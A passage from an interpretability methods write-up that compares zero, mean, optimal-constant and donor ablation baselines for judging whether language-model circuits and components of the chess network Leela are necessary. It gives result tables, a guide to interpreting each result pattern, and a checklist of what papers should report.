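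Its measure of necessity is the extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit instead of a matched random set, as a share of the original accuracy:

| Type of circuit | Circuit-finding method | Necessity with zeros | Necessity with means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | Relevance patching | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 0.49 | 0.49 |
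| Neurons | Relevance patching | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The means preserve the information that a task's prompts share, and on average necessity did not fall sharply when they replaced zeros. This suggests that the circuits had not looked necessary mainly because zero ablation removed that information. Necessity fell most in the neuron circuits that relevance patching found in two Llama models, from 0.48 to 0.39 and from 0.49 to 0.36. Neuron circuits also looked more specific to their tasks under mean ablation, with the first method's average gap rising from 29.4 to 36.1 points.

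This is reassuring about language-model circuits with many parts, but it offers less support for a zero ablation of one head or one square in Leela. Differences between baselines can average out over dozens of components. When Li and Janson ablated single components of GPT-2-small, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeros and 33.0% as much as means for the median component, which suggests a wide gap between the two fixed baselines. The circuit study also compared only two fixed baselines, which can agree because both are harmful in the same way, and its tasks included no multi-step problems.

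### What each pattern supports

Disagreement between baselines is informative if the researcher tested them all on the same positions and with the same score. The table applies only when the positions require look-ahead and there are enough donors to average out the effects of individual draws.

| Result | Reasonable inference | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every baseline does harm, including the optimal constant | The network's play depends on information that varies with the position and passes through this component | The information may not be a plan. Easy positions and same-plan donors can test this. |
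| Only zero or mean ablation does harm | The damage probably comes from removing a constant or inserting an unsuitable value, so there is little evidence of planning | A good default or a backup may hide a real contribution under the other baselines |
| Only donors with a different plan do harm | The component can influence the choice of plan, but the network can manage without its information on these positions | The size of the effect includes the false plan, and a backup may supply the missing information |
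| The optimal constant is harmless overall but harmful for one type of plan | The constant probably acts as a default plan, and the component helps the network depart from it | The affected group may be small, or harder for other reasons. New positions of the same type can test this. |
| No baseline does harm | The experiment found no sign that the network needs this component on these positions | Backups may compensate, or the positions may not need the component. Joint ablation can test for backups. |

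To let readers tell these cases apart, a paper should report:

- the exact activation it replaced, with code, and the steps at which it did so if the network has memory
- the source of each baseline, including the reference positions, the rule for choosing donors, and separate fitting and test results for any optimized constant
- results for at least one fixed baseline and one set of donors, by type of plan and with the spread across positions
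- the effect of the same ablation on easy positions, and of ablating comparable components on hard ones
- the distance of the replaced and later activations from normal, next to the distance between two sets of normal runs
- any joint ablations, including those that found nothing
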